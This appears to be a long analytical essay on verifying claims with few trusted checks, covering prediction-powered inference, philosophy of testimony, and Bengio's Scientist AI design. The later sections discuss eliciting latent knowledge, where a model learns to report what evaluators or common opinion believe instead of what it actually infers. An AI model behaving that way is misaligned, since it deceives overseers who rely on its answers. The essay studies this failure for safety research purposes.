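Some questions are about a whole body of claims, such as what share of the mushroom species in a guidebook are poisonous. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to answer them with many predictions and a few trusted measurements. The simplest form of the method is an old one from survey sampling, which the paper extends to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

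Suppose there are N unchecked claims and n checked ones. For each claim, f is the prediction, 1 for true and 0 for false, and Y is the truth, which is known only for the checked claims. The estimated share of true claims is

(average of f over the unchecked claims) − (average of f − Y over the checked claims)

The first average takes the predictions at face value. The second measures how far the predictions are too high or too low on average, and subtracting it removes that bias. The two averages come from separate samples, so their variances add:

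variance = var(f − Y)/n + var(f)/N

When N is large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the first term, which is small if the predictions are usually right.

Suppose there are 500 checked and 100,000 unchecked claims, half of them true, and common opinion is used as the prediction. Opinion is wrong about 10% of the claims, equally often in each direction. Then var(f − Y) is 0.10 and var(f) is 0.25, so the variance is 0.0002 + 0.0000025 and the standard error is about 0.014. With the 500 checks alone, the standard error would be √(0.25/500), or about 0.022. Matching the smaller error with checks alone would take about 1,235 of them.

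The method is most useful when the errors in opinion go mostly in one direction. Suppose 56% of the unchecked claims are true according to opinion. Opinion is wrong about 50 of the 500 checked claims, of which 40 are false claims rated true and 10 are true claims rated false. The correction is (40 − 10)/500 = 0.06, so the estimate falls to 50%, give or take about 2.7 points. Treating opinion as fact would have given 56%, give or take 0.3 points, which is wrong despite the small margin of error.

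This corrects the average but doesn't show which of the 56,000 claims that people call true are actually false. Of the 280 checked claims that people call true, 240 are true, so another such claim is true with a probability of about 86%. To do better on a particular claim, the predictor needs evidence about that claim. The average correction can also hide errors that cancel. In the unbiased example, the correction is zero on average even though people are wrong about one claim in ten.

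The original method can do worse than the checks alone if the predictions are poor. With these sample sizes, it does better only if opinion is wrong about fewer than roughly 25% of claims. *PPI++* (2023) solved this by adding a weight, chosen from the data, that sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions. The adjusted method is essentially never worse than the checks alone. In the unbiased example, the best weight is about 0.8, which lowers the standard error from 0.0142 to 0.0135.

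A more serious problem arises if the model making the predictions was trained on the checked answers. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method is valid only if the predictions are made independently of the data used for the correction. Scientist AI's Predictor conditions on every factual observation in its dataset, so it should reproduce all of them. If it were checked against those same observations, the measured error would be zero, however inaccurate its other predictions were. Its developers would have to keep some verified facts out of training to audit it.

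Holding verified facts back from training is a serious loss when they are scarce. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) avoid most of this loss by dividing the facts into parts and training several models, each without one of the parts. They then correct each model with the part it has not seen. They found that this gives more precise and more stable results than setting aside one fixed portion. For a large world model, though, training several copies may cost more than collecting extra facts.

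The percentage of claims checked is a poor guide to whether enough have been checked. Waguih and Berti-Équille consider the trusted answers used to compare truth-discovery algorithms too few for a systematic comparison, because they generally cover less than 10% of the data. But by Hoeffding's bound, checking 10% of 1,000 claims gives a margin of error of about 14 points, while checking 0.5% of 100,000 claims gives about 6 points, because the second sample has 500 checks and the first has 100.

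### Matching latents to their meanings

The calculations so far are for a model that already has separate variables for what is true and what people believe. Researchers on disentanglement have studied how many labels it takes to learn separate variables. They train a network on pictures of, for example, coloured shapes, aiming for each latent variable to represent one property, such as colour, size or position. Researchers had already proved that this is impossible without labels or built-in assumptions, because other arrangements of the latents can explain the pictures equally well.

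Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained more than 52,000 models on four sets of simple images to find out how much labels help. They used either 100 or 1,000 labelled images, and 100 images made up between 0.01% and 0.5% of each dataset. When they trained many models without labels and used the labels only to pick the best, 100 labels were enough to identify good models. Using the same 100 labels during training worked better still.

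Performance fell only slightly when each label had a 10% chance of being random, or when the labels were rounded to five possible values. Locatello and colleagues concluded that labeling more properties coarsely is better than labeling fewer precisely. If this carries over to world models, a thousand rough measurements on many subjects would help more than a few precise ones, provided the errors are random.

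But these images were unusually easy because their properties varied independently, whereas truth and common belief are correlated. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied correlated properties with 4,260 models in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. They give the example of foot length and body height, which a network may merge into a single "size" variable. They proved that if a model assumes independent latent variables but the real properties are correlated, it can't match the data as well by keeping the properties apart as by mixing them, so training favours mixing them.

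Scientist AI need not have this fault, because its causal models can represent a belief that depends on the truth. In practice, though, a network's training data rarely includes cases where the two differ. Träuble and colleagues found that a small number of labels could repair the mixed latents after training. They also tried pairs of images that differ in only some properties, without labelling which ones. A comparable pair for a world model might be two records of a bridge, one from before it closed and one from an hour after, when most people still say it is open.

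*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) gives some of these findings a mathematical basis. It presents an estimator that matches learned latents to human concepts, with guarantees for a finite number of labels. The estimator relies on earlier training to have produced suitable latents, so its task is closer to choosing between two mirror-image solutions than to finding rare exceptions. A few labels may be enough to show which latent represents truth and which represents belief, but only if the network has learned both.

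### Rare facts in a trained network

For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, 299 checks provide the same evidence whether the dataset contains a thousand other records or a trillion. But a neural network learns by reducing its average error, so it may learn little from a kind of record that makes up a very small part of the data.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues showed this with invented biographies in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random. They trained language models of various sizes on a mix of these biographies and ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of four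 times as many people, had near-zero accuracy at 30% biographies and 80% accuracy at 40%.

Longer training barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the text, the smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, and both remained near zero. Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A network minimizes its average error by using its capacity where it reduces that error most, and below a certain share of the text, storing the biographies reduces it less than other uses would. The critical share falls as models grow, so these percentages don't apply to much larger models. But knowledge-dense data can be very scarce in practice. Less than 0.1% of the training text for OLMo 2, an openly documented language model, comes from Wikipedia.

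The same reasoning suggests that a network may gain little by separating truth from consensus. Suppose verified facts are 0.1% of the records and the consensus is right about 99% of them. Only one record in 100,000 then shows a difference between the two. A dataset of a billion records would contain 10,000 such cases, far more than an ideal reasoner would need. But if a network always gives the consensus a probability of 0.99, its average error is at most about 0.00008 bits per record higher than if it predicted the truth with certainty. Almost any other improvement would reduce the average error more.

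Gu and colleagues did not test verified data, so the comparison has limits. Their biographies were arbitrary facts that nothing else in the text could help to predict, whereas a measurement of a mushroom is related to what people write about mushrooms. A predictor also doesn't have to memorise every anchor, since it is more important to learn in general when people are wrong. However, they found a similar threshold when they replaced the biographies with a general skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points. So a network won't necessarily learn a rule just because the rule is short.

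They suggest making each fact appear more often, either by keeping only a random part of the rare dataset or by adding shorter restatements of the same facts. The first method is a poor fit for anchors, because checks on many different claims are more informative than repeated checks on a few. Restating each measurement in several ways keeps the full range of claims, as long as the records make clear that the restatements describe the same measurement.

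In ordinary training, showing a record ten times is much like claiming to have observed it ten times. For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues instead require an objective whose only minimum is the posterior, on every query. If developers can build one, they can query the network about verified claims more often without changing the right answers. The extra queries would focus training on those claims but add no evidence. By varying the share of factual queries and looking for a threshold, developers could test whether a real network would then separate truth from consensus.

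### The data requirement in the Scientist AI design

Bengio and colleagues don't say how many verified facts their design needs. They say that the dataset must be of "sufficient size", and their formal condition, Requirement 3.16, concerns only what happens as the dataset grows without limit:

I(Dₙ; W) → I(O; W) as n → ∞

I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Dₙ is the dataset of n records, W is the causal model of the world, and O is everything potentially observable. The data must eventually reveal as much about the causal model as all possible observations could. A dataset could meet this requirement after a thousand records or only after more than anyone will ever collect. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate need not fall steadily as records are added.

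The requirement also doesn't ensure that any of the records are anchors. O includes communication acts as well as factual observations, and a statement is directly observable only if it has some chance of entering the dataset. Suppose nobody ever tests a mushroom for poison and no other observation settles which species are poisonous. Then the facts about poison are not part of O, and a dataset made up entirely of residents' reports could satisfy Requirement 3.16 while leaving the two models of the region equally likely.

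## Whether a few checks can justify trust in testimony

People take nearly everything they believe about history, medicine and distant places from others, and they have checked hardly any of it. Philosophers disagree about whether the few checks people have made are what makes their trust reasonable. Plato thought that second-hand knowledge was impossible. Burnyeat's *How do I know?* recalls Plato's example of jurors who correctly decide who committed a crime after hearing from eyewitnesses. Plato held that only an eyewitness could know who did it. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most philosophers now accept that people gain knowledge from each other's word, but they disagree about how and when.

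Reductionists think trust in testimony needs support from perception, memory and inference, while non-reductionists think it is as basic as trust in one's own eyes. The two camps therefore disagree about how many checks a person needs and whether trust earned on one subject extends to another.

### Hume and Reid

David Hume, in *Of Miracles*, a section of his Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding (1748), argued that people trust reports only because they have usually found them to match the facts. He thought nothing in an assertion itself guarantees its truth, so people have to learn from experience how far to trust witnesses, just as they learn what weather to expect in June.

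Hume's method was to count the instances on each side and subtract the smaller number from the larger. He wrote that a hundred against fifty gives only a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one gives a fairly strong assurance. Subtraction can help show whether a source is mostly right or mostly wrong, but it is a poor way to estimate how often the source is right. A difference of 50 could come from 100 agreements and 50 disagreements, which is 67% accuracy, or from 1,050 agreements and 1,000 disagreements, which is 51%.

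Hume's view implies that justifying trust in testimony takes a great many checks, though he never gave a number. He thought the strength of testimony varies with the kind of report and the kind of fact. His example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. The accounts were true, but Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly. Frost was unlike anything in the prince's experience, so his everyday trust in witnesses was not enough and he needed very strong testimony. On Hume's view, trust extends to a new subject only as far as experience gives some reason to think it is like the old ones.

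Thomas Reid, another Scottish philosopher, argued in his Inquiry into the Human Mind (1764) that people begin by trusting what others say and learn from experience to limit that trust. He thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. If trust came from experience, he argued, it would be weakest in small children, but it is strongest in them. This is good evidence about where trust comes from, though it doesn't show that the trust is justified. To justify it, Reid compared testimony with the senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* summarizes his argument as the claim that any reason for treating perception as a basic source of justification also applies to testimony. The comparison is imperfect because speakers, unlike the senses, may intend to deceive.

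Modern non-reductionists say that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe a speaker unless she has some reason for doubt. On this view, she needs no checks before trusting a speaker on any subject. Checks matter only because they can give her a reason for doubt. A newcomer to the mushroom region could believe the residents until something contradicted them, which would never happen if nobody tested a mushroom or fell ill.

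Critics say this permits gullibility. The encyclopedia gives the example of a reader who knows nothing good or bad about an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. In another example, aliens drop a notebook that seems to say, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt the notebook, but believing it would still seem irrational.

### Coady's objections

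In *Testimony: A Philosophical Study* (1992), the Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady attacked Hume's view, which he read as reductionist. *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony* (O'Brien, 2020) describes this as the standard interpretation. Coady's specific target was global reductionism, the view that a person must have grounds that don't rest on testimony for thinking testimony reliable in general.

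Coady objected that nobody has checked enough reports firsthand to justify trusting testimony in general. A person can compare reports only with what she has seen for herself, which covers a tiny share of what she believes. She can't even confirm her own date of birth from memory. Hume obscured this problem by appealing to what people in general have observed, as when he wrote that nobody has seen a dead man come to life "in any age or country". No individual could observe that, so Hume had to rely on other people's reports and was using testimony to support testimony. The same problem arises when someone relies on Bill to confirm what Alice said and on Carly to confirm that Bill is honest, because the checks either lead back to Alice or go on forever.

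Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, accepts this objection. But the small share of reports that people check matters less than which reports they check. People mostly check reports about nearby, everyday matters, such as whether a shop is open, and hardly ever those about ancient history or the causes of disease, so the checked reports are nothing like a random sample. Checking more reports about shops would still give them no sample of reports about disease.

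Lipton compares one possible defence of global reductionism to a telescope. A person first confirms by her own observation that her acquaintances are reliable. She then trusts their judgment about whom else to believe, those people's judgment about others, and so on, until she trusts strangers whose reports she could never check. Lipton thinks this rests too much trust on too little evidence. Suppose each person is right 90% of the time about whether to trust the next. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all six judgments in a chain of six are right is only 53%. Several separate chains leading to the same claim would help, but not if they all rely on the same folklore.

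The telescope argument also needs the right kind of check. Lipton notes that a careful version would track an acquaintance's accuracy about things she saw separately from her accuracy about things she heard from others. A neighbour who observes the weather accurately may still be too quick to believe rumours.

Coady also asked which reports Hume would count together. People generally learn from others who the experts are, so applying the rule "experts are usually right about their field" already relies on testimony. Grouping reports by content is no easier. A report of fever in a distant port is both medical and geographical, so if someone has found medical reports unreliable and geographical ones reliable, Hume's method gives two answers about whether to trust it. Lipton replies that every inference from past observations faces this problem, since people can always classify what they observe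 in several ways. He is right that the problem isn't specific to testimony, but anyone who extends trust beyond the checked reports still has to choose a grouping, and the checks alone don't determine which one is right.

Coady put most weight on a third objection, that Hume's project is incoherent. If people have to discover whether reports agree with the facts, they might discover that all reports are false. Coady thought this impossible, because nobody could work out what such reports meant, children could not learn the language, and the utterances would not really be reports.

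Lipton doubts that Hume needs this possibility. People contradict each other, so some reports must be true, but we still have to find out which ones. A juror who hears two witnesses contradict each other can test both without assuming that either is honest. Lipton also points out that checking would still be informative if Coady were right about meaning. Someone whose checks all failed would conclude that she didn't understand these people, or that they weren't speaking a language at all. She would have no more reason to rely on them than if she had found them to be liars. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* goes further, arguing that Coady misinterpreted Hume and that Hume's account of testimony is better than Coady's.

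### How much truth understanding requires

Coady used the argument about language to support trust in testimony. If people could not understand each other unless many reports were true, then the fact that they do understand each other is a reason to trust reports, and this reason does not depend on checks.

Suppose a visitor hears people say a certain word whenever it is dry and never when it is wet. It makes much more sense for her to translate the word as "dry" than as "raining", which would mean that everyone is always wrong about the weather. Coady drew on the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that an interpretation is mistaken if it makes most of a speaker's beliefs false in the interpreter's own view. An interpreter must therefore agree with most of what a speaker believes.

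A speaker and an interpreter can agree and both be wrong. Davidson tried to show that they can't both be mostly wrong by imagining an interpreter who knows everything. She too would have to agree with most of the speaker's beliefs, he argued, so most of them must be true. Coady rejected this argument, and Lipton explains what is wrong with it by imagining an interpreter whose beliefs are mostly false. If she agrees with most of what the speaker believes, the speaker's beliefs are mostly false too.

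Lipton also repeats an objection by the British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker. The beliefs that Davidson says people must share, such as that rain is wet, are mostly too obvious to state. People usually assert things their hearers don't already know, and the argument guarantees nothing about those assertions.

The mushroom region shows how little the argument covers. The residents can understand the word "poisonous", because they know that poison makes people ill and they avoid eating anything they call poisonous, and still be wrong about most species. The argument makes it hard to suppose that people are always wrong about things everyone can see, but a couple of checks would rule that out too. A common belief could still be worthless on a subject where few people can see the facts.

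### Fricker's local reductionism

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees with Coady that global reduction is hopeless, because children acquire both their language and their picture of the world by simply trusting others. But she thinks nobody needs it, because a hearer has to decide only whether to believe a particular speaker on a particular occasion, which requires grounds for trusting that speaker about that matter. This position is called local reductionism.

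Fricker sets out the argument for a presumptive right to trust in order to find its weak point:

1. People often gain knowledge from testimony.
2. A hearer generally can't confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people can gain knowledge from testimony only if they have a right to trust speakers without such confirmation.
4. So they have that right.

She rejects the second step. She argues that it seems plausible only to someone who confuses confirming that one speaker is trustworthy with confirming that testimony in general is reliable.

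Fricker's first approximation to trustworthiness is that if the speaker were to assert the claim on this occasion, the claim would be true. The word "were" matters because if you have seen for yourself that it is raining, you know that a neighbour who says so is right, but you have learned nothing about her. Grounds for trusting her have to be facts about her, such as her eyesight, her character or her past accuracy. Fricker also wants the hearer to judge the speaker's trustworthiness before considering how believable the claim is, and only then to weigh the testimony against the other evidence. Bayes' rule similarly separates the speaker's trustworthiness, which affects the likelihood, from the claim's believability, which is the prior.

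A track record is one source of such grounds. If a friend has told you several times that he has a new pet, and each time you have visited and found one, you have reason to believe him the next time. How many checks you need depends on the speaker and the subject, and sometimes you need none. Fricker points out that even a notoriously inaccurate person is usually right about what she had for breakfast. But a generally reliable person may be unreliable about a notoriously tricky subject or one she is emotionally involved in. Checking a speaker on one subject therefore doesn't automatically justify trusting her on another. Fricker thinks that useful generalisations about reliability will concern particular types of speaker and subject rather than testimony as a whole.

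How demanding local reductionism is depends on what counts as a check. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes local reductionists as requiring grounds that don't rest on testimony at all. Fricker asks only that the hearer not rely on the speaker's own testimony. The hearer could then compare the speaker's claims with a reference book or with what other people say. This makes checking far easier and is how most people do it, but it can't expose a speaker's error that also appears in the book.

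Opponents argue that requiring even local checks is too strict. A three-year-old seems justified in believing her parents, although she hasn't tested their reliability. A traveller seems justified in believing a stranger's directions to her hotel, although she has no record of the stranger's accuracy. One reply is that the traveller can use the context, since locals usually know their way around and rarely gain anything by misdirecting a visitor. This reply is harder to apply to young children, and Fricker later accepted a hybrid view on which adults need positive grounds for trust but young children don't.

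A further objection is that people are poor at telling when a speaker is lying, as some social psychologists have found. This is a serious problem for hearers who rely on a speaker's manner, but a smaller one for those who rely on track records, because comparing past statements with the facts doesn't require skill at spotting liars.

### Inference to the best explanation

Lipton thinks that Coady's arguments succeed against one kind of reduction but not another. Premise reduction would justify every belief from testimony using only facts that a person knows without testimony, and Lipton agrees that there are too few such facts. Rule reduction would show only that people evaluate testimony by the same rules of inference they apply to other evidence. Lipton considers this achievable and proposes that the main rule is inference to the best explanation, in which people accept whatever would,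 if true, best explain their evidence.

Applied to testimony, the rule is that a hearer should believe a claim when its truth is part of the best explanation of why the speaker made it. Other explanations are that the speaker is lying or mistaken. People don't usually reason this way consciously. In one of Lipton's examples, a ticket seller says that a return to Sheffield costs £36, and the traveller simply believes her. If she had said 36 pence or £36,000, the traveller would have wondered why. Lipton suggests that people accept most reports by default and reason about them when the content or circumstances seem odd.

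This approach can use evidence that Hume's counting leaves out. Agreement between witnesses usually supports what they say, but it can also be a sign that they colluded or relied on the same bad source. The hearer has no fixed rule for telling these cases apart, so she has to ask which explanation fits everything else she knows.

A defender of global reduction could try the same method. She might argue that her own few checks have mostly come out well, and that reports on unrelated subjects fit together and fit what she perceives. The best explanation, she could say, is that people are mostly honest and well informed, which would support trust even on subjects where she has checked nothing. Coady also appealed to this kind of fit, but did not claim that it could make trust independent of testimony. The argument is better than Hume's counting, but it is only as strong as the case against rival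 explanations, such as the shared folklore behind the mushroom reports.

The number of checks a person needs before trusting testimony depends on how many explanations for its accuracy remain plausible. The explanation she accepts determines how far she can extend that trust. Suppose a traveller follows a stranger's directions and finds the hotel. If the best explanation is that the stranger knows the neighbourhood, this one check supports trusting her directions to the station as well, but not her views on mushrooms. If the check also shows that the stranger is honest, she is probably honest about mushrooms too, but she may still repeat false folklore that she believes.

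## The case for and against carry-over to text-only domains

A predictor may have assays for mushrooms and cuff readings for blood pressure, but people will also ask it why a mayor resigned. Carry-over means that it still distinguishes what is true from what people say on such subjects, where it has no anchors. It might do this by using what it has learned about its sources or by drawing inferences from related measured facts. It might also apply the same meaning of "true" to every subject because they all share the same words and format.

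### Source reliability on a new subject

Suppose we check what two local writers say about mushrooms and find that each is right 90% of the time. Both now write that the mayor resigned because he was ill. Starting from even odds, each assertion multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.1 = 9, provided that the writers err independently and are as reliable about mayors as about mushrooms. The table shows how much the result depends on those two conditions.

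| What the predictor assumes | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both writers are 90% reliable and independent | 81 to 1 | 99% |
| Both are 90% reliable, but one copied the other | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Both are independent, but only 60% reliable about mayors | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| Both are independent, and 90% and 60% are equally likely | 6.9 to 1 | 87% |

Disagreement between unchecked reports can reveal that some sources are unreliable. Two writers who are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of claims, even if they are never wrong about the same claim. If they agree on only half of their claims about mayors, at least one of them is right less than 90% of the time on that subject. High agreement is less informative, because both may be repeating the same gossip. So a predictor can use text alone to lower its estimate of its sources' reliability, but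 not to confirm that a high estimate is correct.

Whether a writer who is reliable on one subject is also reliable on another depends on why she is reliable. If she is honest about mushrooms, she is probably honest about the mayor too, but her experience of eating the local species doesn't make her more accurate about politics. A predictor can begin to separate these causes if it has checked the same writer on several unrelated subjects, so a few anchors on each of many subjects are more useful for this than a large number on one.

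### Links from measured facts

Anchored facts can also constrain a claim that nobody has measured. If the mayor resigned because he was ill, then he was ill, so medical tests showing that he was healthy would refute the writers' story. Tests showing that he was ill would make the story more likely without proving it, because a sick mayor can still resign over a scandal.

Bengio and colleagues argue for factual latents partly on the grounds that settling one fact constrains every fact connected to it. By contrast, when two people contradict each other, the records of what they wrote can both be true.

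The constraint weakens as the chain gets longer. Suppose that in a chain of yes-or-no facts, each has an 80% chance of matching the one before it, whether that one is true or false. If a claim starts at even odds, a measurement known to be correct gives it odds of 4 to 1 from one link away, but only about 1.6 to 1 from three links away. The links also need evidence of their own. If the predictor knows only from what people say that illness makes mayors resign, part of the chain depends on testimony.

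The Scientist AI design requires one form of carry-over, from past to future. Under Requirement 3.32, every future variable must share its causal mechanism with some past variable, so that predictions about the future reuse what was learned from past data. The requirement does not cover carry-over from one subject to another. The physics of a falling ball will be the same next year, but people may form beliefs about mushrooms differently from how they form beliefs about mayors.

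### Shared format and wording

Bengio and colleagues raise text-only domains as an objection to their own design. Outside mathematics and formal science, most records are communication acts, so the factual format might fail on subjects where it rarely appeared in the Predictor's training data.

Their reply begins with Requirement 4.6, which makes the Predictor use the factual format on every subject people make claims about, so that training adjusts its answers on those subjects.

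The rest of the reply concerns what the Predictor will learn from this. Under Assumption 4.10, with enough data, facts will typically be central to how the causal models that dominate the posterior explain what people say. The argument for this, in Remark 4.7, is that the words "the mayor was ill" name both the content of a communication act and the factual latent, so the most compact model will use one representation for both. A model in which the latent meant something else would need a longer description, and would have to make up for the extra length by explaining the data better.

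Under Assumption 4.11, a Predictor with enough data and computation should not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data rule it out. The supporting argument is that language is compositional, which means that the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and how they fit together. A model that has learned "ill" from medical records and "mayor" from everything else can interpret "the mayor is ill" without having seen that sentence before. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave this as one reason why the design partly avoids the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The design's latents have ordinary English names, so people know where to look for the answer.

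Bengio and colleagues leave both assumptions for experiments to test, and they concede that a model's skill with language doesn't guarantee that a factual latent represents what it should.

That concession matters because a model, like the residents of the mushroom region, can understand a claim and still misjudge it. Compositionality gives us good reason to expect the Predictor to understand questions about mayors, but much less reason to expect it to base its answers on the evidence.

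The training signal from Requirement 4.6 could even pull the latent away from the truth and towards common belief. Suppose common belief about the mayor's affairs is right 80% of the time, and each writer repeats it with 90% accuracy. If the latent stands for common belief, knowing its value leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about what a given writer will say. If it stands for the truth, 0.83 bits remain. A latent that drifts towards belief therefore predicts the text better. This incentive largely disappears if the Explainer also proposes "people here believe that the mayor was ill", because that separate latent can then predict what writers say. Requirement 4.6 allows the Explainer to propose this second latent but doesn't oblige it to do so.

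### A predictor that switches

The main argument against carry-over is that a predictor that reports the truth on subjects with anchors and common opinion on all others fits the data just as well as an honest one. It is right about every factual observation, because those all concern anchored subjects, and it can explain the communication acts on text-only subjects equally well. As long as no link connects an anchor to the claims in question, the dataset contains no evidence against it.

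Only the prior can then favour the honest predictor. A switching hypothesis needs an extra rule for when to switch. Under a prior that halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length, a 10-bit rule would make the switching hypothesis 1,024 times less probable than an honest one of otherwise equal length. But nobody knows how long the rule is. "Switch where there are no instruments" is fairly simple, and a switching predictor may be shorter elsewhere because it needn't work out the truth on text-only subjects. If the switching hypothesis were only 2 bits longer overall, the odds would be 4 to 1 against it, giving it a 20% probability that more data of the same kind would never change.

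Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a similar ambiguity in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which people watch through a camera. People train the system to answer questions, using cases they can check. It may become a "direct translator", which reports what it has worked out about the diamond, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the camera would conclude. Both give the same answers in training, but they differ when a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. On a text-only subject, the switching predictor behaves like the human simulator, except that it reports common opinion instead of what a person watching the camera would conclude.

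In the comments on Rob Wiblin's post about his interview with Bengio, readers mainly doubted that Scientist AI could compete with AI agents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents a more relevant challenge. It formalizes the 2021 problem and notes that its results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI.

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which graph the causal relations between facts, a system's decisions and the score it receives. They call a system honest if it gives the answer that its own model of the world makes most probable. Developers can't base the score directly on facts they can't observe. In one example, a system learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer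 would say. The two predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for her to notice.

They prove two theorems about such cases:

- If the evaluator never errs in training but would err in some other situation, a training method may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. This applies to any method that is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training.
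- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator.

The theorem about predictable mistakes shows why the choice of verified facts matters. If a pipeline regularly enters popular errors as facts, the best way to predict its "facts" is to learn what its designers believe. Leaving out anything controversial creates another problem, because the remaining facts would include almost no cases where truth and consensus differ. In the April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin suggested that a rough first version could limit its verified facts to things that 99.9% of people would agree with, and Bengio replied that this was the plan. Such facts would rarely be false, but a predictor that reported consensus on every subject would fit them nearly perfectly, without needing to switch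 between truth and consensus.

The theorem about an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training is less damaging. It shows only that training may go wrong, and it assumes no preference between systems that perform equally well. A prior that favours simpler explanations violates that assumption, so Scientist AI could avoid the failure if the honest predictor is the simpler one. This condition is roughly the content of Assumption 4.10 and Remark 4.7, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it holds.

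Naming the latents in English helps people know which question to ask, but it doesn't ensure that the system answers honestly. Friedl and colleagues already assume that the developers and the system agree on what the variables are and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. Even under these assumptions, the system may learn to give the evaluator's answer.

Bengio has acknowledged that his design doesn't fully solve the problem. In his 2025 talk he argued for a partial guarantee. The system might fail to reveal something it could have deduced, but with enough data and computation, people could trust it when it confidently called a statement true or false. His argument was for statements whose truth follows from the data, and few claims about why a mayor resigned meet that condition.

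### What the domain-shift bound adds

A standard result in learning theory limits how badly a rule learned in one domain can perform in another. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published it in 2010, and Bengio and colleagues cite their work in noting that neural networks can be brittle outside the conditions they trained in. Leaving out the terms for limited samples, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

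Here h is a rule, chosen from some class of rules, that labels claims true or false. S is the source domain (the anchored subjects), T is the target domain (the text-only subjects), and ε_S and ε_T are the rule's error rates in each. ½d is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree in S and how often they disagree in T. λ is the lowest sum of ε_S and ε_T that any single rule in the class can achieve.

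Suppose the class contains both an honest rule that is always right and the switching rule, and that the majority is wrong about 15% of text-only claims. The two rules never disagree in S and disagree on 15% of claims in T, so ½d is at least 0.15. Even with no errors on anchored subjects and λ equal to zero, the bound allows an error rate of 15% or more in T, so it doesn't guarantee better results than repeating the majority view. If the class is flexible enough to give any answers on text-only subjects, as a large neural network may be, ½d reaches 1 and the bound no longer limits the error rate in T.

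A narrower class gives a more useful bound. Suppose the rules can depend only on whether a source is named or anonymous, and that anonymous sources make 30% of the claims in S and 50% of those in T. Then ½d is 0.20. If the learned rule errs on 4% of anchored claims and λ is 0.05, its error rate on text-only claims is at most 29%, and may well be lower.

But narrowing the class can also raise λ. If named sources are honest about mushrooms and lie about mayors, no rule that ignores the subject will work well for both. Developers can estimate d from records whose truth they don't know, because it depends only on how often rules disagree. To estimate λ, they would need to know which claims in T are true, and on a text-only subject they don't. A shared format and a preference for short programs can be understood as ways of narrowing the class, and they help if truth and testimony are related in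 much the same way on every subject.

### Why checkable subjects are unrepresentative

There are good reasons to expect that relation to differ. Instruments work best on things that are physical, present and repeatable, which are also the things people learn about most easily. Villagers who eat the wrong mushroom soon discover their mistake, but they may never discover that they are wrong about the mayor's motives. Sources also have more reason to tell the truth when a false claim could be exposed. A politician who misstates last month's rainfall can expect a correction from the weather service, but nobody can check his claim that he has always admired his rival.

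People are probably more accurate on checkable subjects than on others, so a predictor that applied their reliability on checkable subjects everywhere would overestimate the reliability of testimony on the rest. It can also underestimate it, because scientists often test common opinions they suspect are wrong, and a dataset of their results may therefore contain an unusual number of popular errors.

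When some kinds of claims are checked more often than others, weighting the results can correct for the imbalance. A text-only subject has no results to weight, so any estimate for it has to assume that it resembles the checked subjects in some way.

### Intentions, the unrecorded past and moral claims

Text-only subjects also differ from each other. Bengio and colleagues class people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and write that the best one can generally do is infer their probability. But intentions affect actions, and instruments can record some actions. Suppose that a month after the mayor resigned, the door log of a law firm shows him arriving for work every morning. If this had probability 0.1 when illness was the real reason and 0.5 otherwise, the two writers' 81 to 1 odds for illness fall to about 16 to 1. A predictor can keep learning about intentions this way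 as people act. It can't separate motives that lead to the same actions, and a person's own account of a motive is testimony from someone who may want to look good or may not know the motive.

Questions about the unrecorded past have definite answers, but the evidence may have disappeared. The laws of nature were the same then, which rules out some stories but rarely settles what two kings agreed in private. The surviving texts may also be a biased selection. Suppose half of the chroniclers blamed the losing side for breaking a treaty and half blamed the winners, regardless of who broke it. If 50% of the chronicles that blamed the losers survive but only 5% of those that blamed the winners do, about 91% of the surviving chronicles blame the losers. That majority is no evidence about who broke the treaty. An honest predictor that understood how the texts survived would keep its prior probability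 that the losers broke it, while a switching predictor would answer 0.91.

Philosophers dispute whether there are moral truths. Non-cognitivists think that a sentence such as "torture is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. Bengio and colleagues avoid taking sides by recording such sentences as communication acts, since everyone can agree that a certain person said that torture is wrong. They limit their accuracy argument to claims with a definite truth value, and they don't guarantee that the system will converge on moral truth even if there is one.

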